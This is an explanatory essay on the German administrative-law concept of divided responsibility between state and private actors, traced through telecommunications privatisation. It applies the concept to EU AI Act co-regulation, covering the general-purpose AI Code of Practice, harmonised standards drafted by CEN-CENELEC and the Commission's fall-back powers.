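# Verantwortungsteilung: the division of responsibility between state and private actors, and AI co-regulation

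## What is Verantwortungsteilung, and what stays with the state?

Verantwortungsteilung ("division of responsibility") is a concept in German administrative law for public tasks that private actors carry out, wholly or in part, while the state remains answerable for the result. German lawyers developed it in the 1990s, when the federal government was turning the post office, the telephone network and the railways into companies. These changes raised the question of what the state still owed its citizens once it no longer provided the services itself. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, raises a similar question about who is answerable for the outcome, because it leaves much of its technical detail to private standards bodies. This parallel is an inference, since the lawyers who developed the concept were not writing about AI.

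Verantwortungsteilung separates the question of who does the work from the question of who answers for it, which older thinking treated as one. Schuppert's *Gemeinwohldefinition im kooperativen Staat*, which grew out of a 1999 lecture, says lawyers had long assumed that public administration produces the common good by performing public tasks. He thought this assumption was breaking down. Associations, firms and citizens also contribute to the common good, and the state may prompt their contributions, build them into its own decisions or even make them legally binding. He argued that the state's role therefore shifts from producing the common good to securing it. Political scientists at SFB 597, a Bremen research centre on the changing state, gave a similar description, in which new actors take on responsibility for organising and deciding but the state keeps ultimate responsibility.

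### The quarrel over the lean state

Verantwortungsteilung was a response to a dispute over how much the state should do. Schuppert (2008), in *Wessen Wohl ist das Gemeinwohl?*, borrows a sequence of models from the political scientist Werner Jann. In the 1960s, reformers believed in an active state that would make plans and carry them out itself. The lean state followed in the 1970s and 1980s, with privatisation, less bureaucracy and reviews of which tasks the state could drop. By 1998, the new federal government spoke of an "activating" state that would hand problems back to civil society where it could. Bieling (2009) describes a similar sequence, from the Keynesian welfare state through the lean state to the activating and the ensuring state, and stresses that such models are always politically contested.

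Widespread privatisation came only in the 1990s. The administrative lawyer Friedrich Schoch (2008), in *Gewährleistungsverwaltung*, lists examples and proposals ranging from post, telecommunications and waste disposal to air traffic control, prisons and army barracks. European law encouraged privatisation indirectly. The treaties barred the European Community from ordering member states to privatise, but the single market made the market model hard to resist. Höfling, in *Der Gesundheitsgewährleistungsstaat*, lists further influences, including academic talk of "state failure", management models taken from business, and public budgets in permanent crisis.

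Schoch points out that privatisation takes several forms. A state can give up a task altogether, sell assets, turn an authority into a company while keeping the shares, or keep the task and let private firms carry out parts of it. In many fields the state never simply withdrew, and privatisation often brought new regulation with it, which fitted neither side's picture very well. Höfling also links privatisation to new regulation in health care, warning against equating the new model with deregulation because protecting patients may require new rules.

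German lawyers call this middle ground the Gewährleistungsstaat, or ensuring state, which makes sure a public task is fulfilled without necessarily fulfilling it itself. For Schuppert, its job is to bring together what public and private actors can each contribute, let each work in its own way, and coordinate them for the common good. He distinguishes it from the lean state, which he describes as wavering between fitness and anorexia, and from a state that guards the status quo and everybody's cherished entitlements.

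### Who built it

Schuppert (1998) supplied the programme in a chapter on relieving the state through Verantwortungsteilung. The chapter appeared in *Jenseits von Privatisierung und "schlankem" Staat* ("beyond privatisation and the 'lean' state"), a title that reflects his search for a position between the camps. He traces the term "ensuring state" to a book Martin Eifert published the same year on basic telecommunications services. Franzius, in *Governance und Regelungsstrukturen*, agrees that Eifert coined the term and says that Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a law professor who also sat on the Federal Constitutional Court, developed it. The idea is older than the term, since Schuppert had already published an essay in 1995 on the supposed retreat of the state.

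In 1996 Hans-Heinrich Trute brought the notion of a "regulatory structure" into legal scholarship, a year after the social scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf had used it. Lawyers who use it study the whole arrangement of goals, procedures and organisations through which state regulation and private self-regulation act on each other, rather than only the individual orders that an authority issues to a firm.

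Much of the later work concerned regulated self-regulation, in which private actors make or apply rules within a legal framework that the state sets and supervises. *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates* (2001), which came out of a symposium for Hoffmann-Riem's sixtieth birthday, includes chapters on media, telecommunications, environmental law and the law of public assemblies. In it, Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann discussed where the idea belongs in the system of administrative law and argued that it consists essentially in combining public and private rule-making. Andreas Voßkuhle, later president of the Constitutional Court, wrote about how outside control and self-control are interwoven. In other work he tried to develop this idea into legal doctrine, and he treated institutions that can learn as a basic element.

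Reich (2013), in *Regulierung, Regulierungsrecht und Regulatory State*, collects the arguments for and against regulated self-regulation. Supporters expect that because private rule-makers know their field, their rules will fit better, come faster, cost less to enforce and meet less resistance. Critics point to weak democratic legitimacy, the risk that the rules serve the firms they bind, and institutional arrangements so opaque that nobody can tell who is responsible for what. The last objection matters especially for Verantwortungsteilung, because its purpose is to allocate responsibility.

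### Three levels of responsibility

Under performance responsibility (Erfüllungsverantwortung), the state carries out a task itself, with its own staff and money, and must answer for its mistakes.

Guarantee responsibility (Gewährleistungsverantwortung) applies when private actors do the work. Schoch describes it as a way of securing the result. The state sets goals, procedures and forms of organisation by law, and it supervises. Franzius (2008), in *Gewährleistungsrecht als Erscheinungsform des Verwaltungsrechts*, says that the state meets this responsibility mainly by making rules, but his account of public services also includes choosing a capable provider and deciding who pays when a service that the public needs does not cover its costs. Voßkuhle accepts that providers may help to define the standard they will have to meet, while Matthias Knauff, who wrote a book on the ensuring state,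 rejects this.

The hardest part for the state may be keeping the knowledge it needs to supervise, because an authority that no longer does the work gradually loses its understanding of it. Franzius, borrowing a phrase from Beate Weber, calls this the loss of "provision knowledge". He concludes that the arrangement must include monitoring, evaluation and reporting duties, and that the state cannot shift the whole burden of gathering information onto private firms.

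Fall-back responsibility (Auffangverantwortung) is usually defined as the state's duty to step in when private performance fails, but the literature is not settled on this. Franzius treats it as a burden of justification, meaning that once the state has moved to guaranteeing a task, it needs a reason to switch back. The two views are compatible, since private failure would be the obvious reason, but the duty protects those who depend on the service, while the burden of justification mainly protects the firms that have taken it over.

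There is also no sharp boundary between the levels. A state that sells shares in one of its companies may keep rights to influence the company's management, and Franzius regards the shift from performing a task to guaranteeing it as gradual in such cases.

### Telecommunications after the Bundespost

Schoch calls post and telecommunications practically the model case of the ensuring state, and all three levels of responsibility are visible there. Until the reforms, a federal administration, the Deutsche Bundespost, ran the telephone network itself, a clear case of performance responsibility. In 1994 parliament added Article 87f to the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Under its second paragraph, the companies that emerged from the Bundespost and other private providers supply the services as private business. This ended the state's performance responsibility for telephone calls. It remains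 for sovereign tasks, which the same paragraph keeps in the federation's own administration. The state therefore still regulates the market with its own officials, today at the Federal Network Agency.

The first paragraph of the article requires the federation to ensure appropriate and sufficient services throughout the country, under a federal statute that needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The German verb for "ensure" here is *gewährleisten*, which gives guarantee responsibility its name. Schoch reports that the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on Deutsche Post's exclusive licence to carry letters, held that the constitution opens postal services to competition only within this guarantee.

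In telecommunications, the guarantee takes the form of universal service rules. These rules settle which firm must supply a service that may be unprofitable, and how that firm recovers its costs. Competition alone solves neither problem. For example, several companies may want to serve Hamburg while none wants to serve a remote farm.

Suppose no company will connect the valley at a price its inhabitants can afford. The guarantee has failed there, and the federation has to act. It would have to oblige or pay a company to lay the cable. On the wording of Article 87f's second paragraph, it could not revive the Bundespost to do the work, because the constitution assigns the service to private business. Fall-back responsibility in this field therefore means that the state intervenes while the task stays with private companies. Article 87f does not mention a separate fall-back duty, but the duty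 follows from the guarantee, which would be worth very little if it lapsed at the first failure.

Telecommunications is a favourable case for the concept because the constitution itself sets out the responsibilities of both the state and private actors. Schoch warns that being able to transfer the telephone network to private firms under a complex body of law does not settle whether the water supply should also be transferred.

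### The legal forms

Schuppert also asks which legal forms put a division of responsibility into practice. The oldest he discusses is Beleihung, the conferral of public powers on a private person, who then exercises them towards third parties in his or her own name. Textbook examples include engineers at the technical inspection associations, who test vehicles, and district chimney sweeps when they measure emissions. Older examples include letters of marque for privateers and squads that searched fields for potato beetles. Since the 1990s the federal legislature has treated conferral as an ordinary option, and newer uses include private monitoring of manufacturing processes and certification. Conferral is attractive because it lets the state draw on private expertise without giving up sovereign powers.

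Under a service concession, by contrast, a municipality grants a firm the right to run a service on its own responsibility and at its own economic risk, and the firm earns its money from the users. Schuppert suspects that concessions owed much of their popularity to being outside procurement law at the time. He quotes two lawyers who call the concession a modern instrument of Verantwortungsteilung and then say that it frees the municipality of its responsibility. They can only mean the responsibility for performing the service, since they add that the municipality can still guarantee it. Their wording shows how easily the word "responsibility" can blur the distinction between performing a service and guaranteeing it, which the vocabulary of Verantwortungsteilung is meant to make clear.

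Public-private partnerships have no legal form of their own. The parties use an ordinary private-law contract, less often a public-law one, and sometimes set up a joint company. One of Schuppert's examples is arvato, a subsidiary of the Bertelsmann media group, whose staff began in 2005 to pay housing benefit, collect taxes and run citizens' offices for a local district in northern England.

### Legal doctrine or description?

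Franzius doubts that Verantwortungsteilung tells a court what the state must do. He observes that everyone invokes the shift from performance responsibility to guarantee responsibility, but nobody has worked it out in doctrinal detail. The rights of those involved often remain unclear, and there are not always standards for private actors' duties. In his view, the ensuring state remains a "rhetorical phrase" unless public bodies also receive suitable instruments for exercising their responsibility. He finds that the Basic Law's structural principles are not designed for the new division of responsibility, but hardly forbid it either.

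Others would narrow the idea or do without it. According to Franzius, Hans Christian Röhl limits guarantee administration to aims outside the market and leaves the promotion of competition to a separate body of regulatory law. Markus Heintzen rejects recasting administration in these terms. Franzius prefers the wide reading. He credits the concept with bringing order to many privatisations and with clarifying two questions that lawyers must answer field by field: how far an authority can limit itself to setting goals and leave the means to others, and what powers to intervene it must keep.

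Legal historians also question whether the idea is new. Peter Collin defines regulated self-regulation as any coordination of public and private interests that has a settled organisational form and pursues goals that matter for the common good. By that definition, it was common in the nineteenth century. Reich finds the definition useful for historians but insists that the older forms rest on different premises. His example is Swiss vocational training, which guilds ran in most cantons until about the middle of the nineteenth century. Economic freedom, which became a constitutional right in 1874, ended the guilds' control, and masters then had less reason to train apprentices who could leave. In the early twentieth century the state provided funding and gave employers' and workers' organisations the power to set curricula and qualifications. Public and private actors worked together in both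 periods, but the guilds used a freedom they regarded as already theirs, whereas the ensuring state permits private rule-making in order to serve purposes that the state has set.

Dieter Grimm, a former constitutional judge, struggled to find forerunners of regulated self-regulation in his chapter of *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates*. Guilds and universities under the absolute monarchs followed inherited rules that they could not imagine changing, so he prefers to call what they did self-administration. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Margit Seckelmann, writing on municipal tasks, sensibly argues that questions of who is responsible and who performs a task make sense only within the institutions of their time. On that view, cooperation between the state and private bodies predates the 1990s, but the claim that the state remains responsible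 after deliberately handing over a task was newer.

That claim is also the core of the defenders' reply to the charge of vagueness. In a passage that Schoch quotes, Hoffmann-Riem says that the concept of the ensuring state should make the modern state easier to analyse, provoke thought about what the state can steer, and prompt lawyers to develop norms that fit present conditions. He never presented it as a rule from which a court could deduce a judgment. Schoch accepts this but adds that lawyers must translate the concept into existing legal structures and give it precise content, because guiding models are suggestive and easy to mistake for law. The concept then becomes what he calls a law of the consequences of privatisation, which shifts attention from the handover to the duties that remain afterwards.

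A failed law on air traffic control shows that those duties can have force. In 2006 the German parliament voted to allow the sale of 74.9 per cent of Deutsche Flugsicherung, the state-owned company that controls German airspace, but the Federal President refused to sign. He objected to the sale itself and added that, even if the constitution permitted private capital, the planned rules for supervising the privatised company did not satisfy the state's guarantee responsibility for air traffic control. This is the best evidence that the concept is more than descriptive, but it is limited because the refusal rested on Article 87d of the Basic Law, which deals with air traffic administration, and came from a president rather than a court. Guarantee responsibility can stop a bill when a constitutional provision or a statute supports it, but otherwise it looks more like a useful, non-binding checklist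 for legislators.

The checklist applies even where nothing has been privatised. Schoch notes that the state has long borne guarantee responsibility in fields that were always private, such as product safety. The law sets basic safety requirements for products, European standards bodies write the technical detail, private testing bodies check the goods, and public authorities, as Franzius puts it, control the controllers.

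## How does the idea apply to the co-regulation of AI?

AI is one of the fields that were always private, because companies have developed and sold it from the start rather than taking it over from the state. German lawyers who write about AI therefore ask less about what duties the state has after it withdraws from a field, and more about how much rule-making it can leave to companies.

### Rules for oneself and rules for others

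In *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation*, Hoffmann-Riem (2022) applies earlier work on self-regulation to digital companies. He sorts private rules by whom they affect. Some, such as Google's "Responsible AI Practices" of 2018 and Deutsche Telekom's nine guidelines on AI, govern only the conduct of the companies that wrote them. These are promises that users cannot legally enforce.

He speaks of societal self-regulation when people who did not help write the rules also follow them. One example is the robots exclusion protocol, a technical convention that lets website operators shut out the programs that search engines use to collect pages. A group of experts drew it up, and Google and Facebook adopted it. Rules written by a single company can also qualify, because its technical standard can become binding in practice once it prevails in the market.

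Hoffmann-Riem uses the terms hybrid regulation and co-regulation for cases where public bodies help to write the rules or decide what effect the rules have. In German IT security law, for example, operators of critical infrastructure and their associations may propose security standards, and a federal office checks whether the proposals meet the legal requirements.

He treats regulated self-regulation separately, and his main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It encourages associations to draft codes of conduct that spell out its requirements. The supervisory authority examines each draft an association submits and approves it if the safeguards are sufficient. If a code covers several member states, the European Commission can declare it generally valid throughout the EU. This differs little from co-regulation, since in both examples an authority judges a text that an industry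 has drafted.

### Why involve companies at all?

A constitutional state protects the freedom of individuals and companies to order their own affairs. Hoffmann-Riem regards self-regulation as a sensible way to exercise that freedom.

The common practical arguments for involving private actors are expertise and speed. Eifert notes in *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit* that the developers of a new technology know more than the regulator about its risks and about efficient ways to reduce them. Spiecker gen. Döhmann thinks in *Staatliche oder private Algorithmenregulierung?* that parts of the AI industry might accept limits that governments could hardly push through quickly, least of all internationally. Observers could also compare how different private approaches work.

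Hoffmann-Riem still has strong reservations. He argues that the quasi-monopolies of the platform economy design their services primarily for their own interests, and serve citizens' interests only where doing so is useful to them. He draws on the lawyer Heike Schweitzer, who calls platforms "private legislators". For instance, Airbnb sets the cancellation terms for rentals, and Uber sets the rules for the transport contracts it arranges. The public has hardly any chance to debate such rules before they take effect. He thinks state regulation of this self-regulation has so far failed to end the imbalance of power.

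He also describes how a cooperative procedure can go wrong. Competition authorities have often closed cases against internet companies in return for voluntary commitments, which spares the authorities a difficult burden of proof and the companies a fine. But a company that expects such a settlement has a reason to exploit its market power as far as it can in the meantime.

His evidence comes mostly from search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, and does not necessarily apply to companies that develop AI models. Spiecker gen. Döhmann offers some support for extending it to them. She observed in 2020 that only a few actors could meet the conditions on which AI depends, above all using very large amounts of data and constantly adjusting the algorithms to new data.

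### Where the lawyers disagree

By 2020, the debate on AI had adopted the vocabulary of responsibility. *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (Eifert 2020) collects the papers from a workshop for Hoffmann-Riem's eightieth birthday, including one by Timo Rademacher with "a new architecture of responsibility" in its title. But agreeing that the state is responsible for something does not settle how much the law requires it to do.

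Eifert bases the state's responsibility on its duty to protect fundamental rights. The state must provide sufficient protection, but legislators may choose how, and they have more discretion when nobody can foresee how a technology will develop. He therefore warns against deriving detailed rules for AI from the constitution. Spiecker gen. Döhmann thinks the law demands even less. She writes that it gives the state many grounds for regulating but hardly any that oblige it to do so.

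Schmidt and Vöneky (2021), in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien*, take the strictest position. They argue from international human rights law, which binds every state whatever its constitution says, that states must regulate companies whose activities create special risks. They include the possibility of an AI more capable than humans, which they consider unlikely but catastrophic, and say governments should not ignore it.

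There is also disagreement about who should write the detailed rules. Eifert would like industries to write many of them, because general legal terms mean little until somebody translates them for a particular use. He cites environmental law as evidence that this can succeed, but treats data protection as a warning, because in more than twenty years Germany produced only two recognised codes of conduct, one for insurers and one for companies that use geographical data. He considered spontaneous self-organisation at least as unlikely in AI. Programmers, he suspected, care less for institutions, many applications come from newcomers with few connections, the business ideal is disruption, and the field is international. He concluded that the state has to make the industry both willing and able to organise itself.

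Spiecker gen. Döhmann worries more about the people the rules are meant to protect, who have no say in private rule-making and often do not know it is happening. Industries usually regulate themselves when they expect the state to step in if they do not, and she argues that self-regulation works better the stronger this threat is. But if the state already has precise plans, companies merely anticipate them and have little freedom left. Companies are free when the state has no such plans, but then nobody represents the people affected.

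She is also wary of private certification because certifiers depend on fees from the companies they examine. Rating agencies had the same arrangement before the financial crisis, and it served the public badly. Yet she concludes that the choice between private and public structures is secondary, because private regulation without state influence is neither very effective nor legitimate.

Schmidt and Vöneky criticise a German road traffic provision of 2017 that permits highly automated driving if the driver uses the function "as intended". The statute does not define the intended use, so the carmaker can define it. They argue that this allows self-regulation in a high-risk field without adequate standards, and that it may breach the constitutional requirement that laws be clear. They also criticise the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for requiring only a conformity assessment, in some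 cases by the company itself, whereas medicines need strict authorisation.

Under their alternative, an independent commission of experts, rather than the company, would assess each high-risk product and work out scenarios of possible damage. Before selling the product, the company would pay a proportionate sum into a fund to cover such damage. It would get the money back after perhaps five to ten years if no harm had occurred. In the meantime, it would have to collect data on the product's effects, and the experts would reassess the risk every year.

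The scheme gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk, and it does not depend on a regulator getting a single admission threshold right. But it needs enough experts who understand the product and do not work for its maker. Schmidt and Vöneky themselves list this as a challenge, and the same shortage of knowledge led Eifert to look to industry.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

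All these texts appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so none of them covers the Code of Practice that followed in July 2025. Applying the three levels of responsibility to the code is therefore an inference.

The code covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built by other companies into their own products. Eifert had described in general terms how a company that uses AI often installs a module it did not develop and cannot see into, so that a fault in the module spreads to every product that contains it. He suggested that software developers should have to watch for risks after the sale, as manufacturers do under product law.

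The AI Act places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose AI models. All of them must prepare documentation and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, with some relief for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

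These duties are broad, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell them out. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is responsible for encouraging and facilitating these codes. It appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment, and the model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline, which slightly weakens the argument that co-regulation is fast.

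In Hoffmann-Riem's terms this is co-regulation, since a public body organised the drafting and the Commission decides what legal effect the text has. It is unusual because independent experts wrote the text, although the companies concerned lobbied over it. This partly meets Schmidt and Vöneky's wish for such experts, but the experts wrote general rules and have no ongoing role in judging individual models.

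#### What the safety chapter asks

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it must write a framework explaining how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. The developer must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must test the model and, as a rule, have independent outside evaluators test it too. It must report the results to the AI Office, normally by release. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for the first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

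The hardest decision is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The code requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. But the developer chooses the tiers, which resembles the arrangement Schmidt and Vöneky criticised in road traffic law, where the manufacturer defines the decisive term. The developer must still justify its choice to the AI Office, a public authority that can object. How much protection this gives depends on whether the AI Office knows enough to judge whether the developer has set the tiers cautiously or to suit itself.

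#### Who signed, and what signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

The signatures from so many competing companies are consistent with Eifert's doubts about self-organisation in AI and fit his advice, because the industry did not organise itself. A statute set the duties and the deadline, a public office ran the process, and the companies had to decide whether to join. The case also fits Spiecker gen. Döhmann's image of the shadow of the law. The legal pressure was very strong, since the duties applied from August 2025 whether or not a company signed.

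Meta therefore has the same duties under the Act as its competitors. Signing the code changes how a company shows that it fulfils them. A signatory may rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available, while a company that does not sign must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. The Commission announced that it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, and not the code, provide a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever meets a standard also meets the law.

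#### The three levels

Performance responsibility covers little here. Public institutions wrote the binding duties, and the Commission's own officials supervise compliance with them, but the companies develop the models and make them safe.

Guarantee responsibility lies with the Commission. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it assessed the code and declared it adequate on 1 August 2025. Under Article 56, the AI Office must also aim to have signatories report regularly on what they have done and with what result. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

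The power to examine a model directly matters most for the problem that Franzius calls the loss of provision knowledge. A telecommunications regulator could inherit officials who had run a network. No European authority has built a large AI model, so the AI Office has to acquire such knowledge from the companies it supervises, from outside experts or through its own tests.

Hoffmann-Riem's worry about competition cases also applies to the code's first year. The Commission said that it would treat signatories who did not immediately fulfil every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them to comply. Since it could not yet fine model developers, it gave up little by doing this. If the leniency continued indefinitely, however, companies would have a reason to sign the code and delay complying with it.

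Fall-back responsibility depends on whether a company or the code fails. If a company breaks its duties, the Commission can require it to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission issue common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The wording is less clear about a code that passes the assessment but later works poorly, although the AI Office can encourage a revision.

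In both situations the Act provides that the Commission "may" act, which is weaker than a duty to step in and closer to Franzius's burden of justification. If the Commission did act, it would take over only the rule-making. The work itself would stay with private companies, as with the telephone network.

Energy reporting shows why the guarantor has to check the code as well as the companies. The Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. On the form that accompanies the code, developers report the energy used in training, but for the model's later operation they report the amount of computation instead. In 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into gaps between the code and the Act on energy reporting. The Ombudsman has no power over the developers and cannot bind the Commission, but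 can ask it to explain why a company could follow the code and still report less than the Act requires.

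## Who writes and checks the technical rules for high-risk AI in the EU?

The Code of Practice applies only to general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and recognising faces. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy.

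The Act takes this arrangement from EU product safety law, which has used it since 1985, as the European Commission noted in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry opened in September 2025. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this approach with the one the EU took in the GDPR and its other digital laws. Neither the Act nor the Commission uses the German levels of responsibility, so matching those levels to the steps of the procedure is an inference.

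### From the statute to the Official Journal

Parliament and the Council set the general requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no maximum error rate for, say, a program that ranks job applicants. Setting general requirements by law is part of guarantee responsibility.

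The Commission then decides which standards it wants. It sent its first standardisation request in 2023, before the legislators adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that fits the final text. A Commission Q&A lists ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and were free to refuse, but they accepted and must now report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The request and the reports are also instruments of guarantee responsibility.

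JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the technical rules. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials may attend and explain the law, but the experts decide on the wording. If writing the rules is the public task, private actors perform it at this step, and the state has no performance responsibility.

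The finished draft goes out for public enquiry, during which national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the notice for the German edition of the quality management standard, set a comment period from 20 February to 20 April 2026. The national bodies then normally vote on whether the draft becomes a European standard. DIN, a private association, votes for Germany, so the German government does not make the decision.

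When the standard is ready, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the request and gives the protection that the Act requires. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted final responsibility for this quality control but said that it may not interfere in technical content as long as a standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. This limit is hard to maintain because the Commission cannot judge whether a standard satisfies the law without judging technical content, such as whether a test for accuracy is good enough.

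If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation gives the standard legal effect. Under Article 40, a system that meets a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, who must show that the system breaks the law. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way. Withholding citation is the guarantor's strongest tool, because an uncited standard is much less useful to the companies that helped write it.

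Member states and the European Parliament can formally object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the Act. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Guarantee responsibility therefore continues after approval, although the Commission is reviewing a standard it approved itself.

### When no suitable standard arrives

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called common specifications, if two conditions hold. First, its request to the standards bodies must have failed because none of them accepted it, they missed the deadline, or their standards either do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard for the requirements in question, with none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult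 a forum of stakeholders, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft.

Common specifications correspond to fall-back responsibility for rule-making, since the Commission can adopt them when private standard-setting fails. They create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but are slightly more binding, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The state only stands in for the private rule-makers, since the Commission must repeal the overlapping part of its specifications when the Official Journal later cites a standard on the same requirements.

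As with the Code of Practice, the Commission "may" act but does not have to. The second condition weakens the fall-back further. If the standards bodies miss a deadline but can plausibly promise to deliver soon, a reference is still expected, so the condition is not met. The Commission may therefore have to wait longest when companies and authorities most need rules.

### Cameras in a football stadium

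Suppose a company sells cameras that pick out banned fans at a football stadium, in a country that permits this. The Act treats the product as remote biometric identification, a high-risk use. Under Article 43, the company may assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that it meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Its own staff check the technical documentation and quality management system, and the company signs a declaration that the product complies.

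Without such standards, the company needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. It also needs one if it has applied the standards only in part, or if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction that affects the point at issue. A notified body audits the company's quality management, examines the documentation, and can inspect the training data and run its own tests. It is often a private firm that a national authority has approved and that the company chooses and pays. Spiecker gen. Döhmann's worry about certifiers who depend on their clients' fees applies here too. If the police or the immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead.

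The same cameras, with the same error rate, could therefore need an independent examination one year and not the next if, in the meantime, a private committee finishes its standards and the Commission cites them. The committee then influences who checks the system as well as what counts as accurate enough, and companies that want to avoid an outside assessor have a good reason to see the standards completed.

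This design is defensible if the standard is precise. A company that checks its product against a fixed test and a maximum number of false matches has much less room to judge itself generously than one that decides whether its accuracy is "appropriate". A vague standard would remove the outside assessor and leave the judgment with the company. Authorities could still inspect the system after its sale, so the state's guarantee would not disappear, but any faults they found would be in a product already in use.

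Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that can currently require an outside assessor. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, always assesses it itself, and applying a standard changes only how the company proves compliance. As with biometric systems, some product laws under Annex I let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

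### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives the most detailed account of what the Commission does as guarantor while private experts write the standards. Seven of its officials were registered in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They could speak but did not vote or take part in the drafting. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act, and the other two were less active. Their main job was to explain the Act to the experts and to catch problems before a standard was finished, because in other fields the Commission had often discovered problems only at the end.

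In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards at once. About a dozen officials, some from its Joint Research Centre, commented on the texts using a checklist the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The officials found faults in the technical requirements' level of detail, in how the standards fitted together, and in their structure and scope. The level of detail matters for the stadium cameras because the case for self-assessment assumes that the requirements are detailed enough.

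For many other products, the Commission relies on outside consultants to assess standards. It decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff, and it regards the February review as confirmation that they have the expertise, though this is a self-assessment. Building up knowledge inside the authority is the right response to what Franzius calls the loss of provision knowledge. But only a dozen people cover ten technical subjects, several of which are still open research problems.

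The Commission also declined to use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. It found that the standard differed from the Act in its concept of risk and in its overall purpose. International management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can relate to its own objectives, whereas the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system might satisfy the ISO definition by controlling its losses on bad loans, but the Act's definition also covers harm to applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. Organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 are also expected to consider effects on individuals, which narrows the gap, but the Commission still judged it too wide for Article 17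 and had a new standard written. This decision is the best evidence that the Commission exercises real control, because adopting the existing standard would have saved time when time was already short.

The Commission was more cautious about using its fall-back power to adopt common specifications. In its reply, it expressed concern about the delays and said it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with them, but it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be deficient. It did not say what would happen if the standards continued to be delayed.

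### The delay and the new dates

Adam Leon Smith recounts in his newsletter on AI standards that the standards were due by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC moved their adoption to 2026. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026 and those for products a year later. Companies risked having to meet requirements before anyone had worked out the technical details.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal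 with the comments in the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

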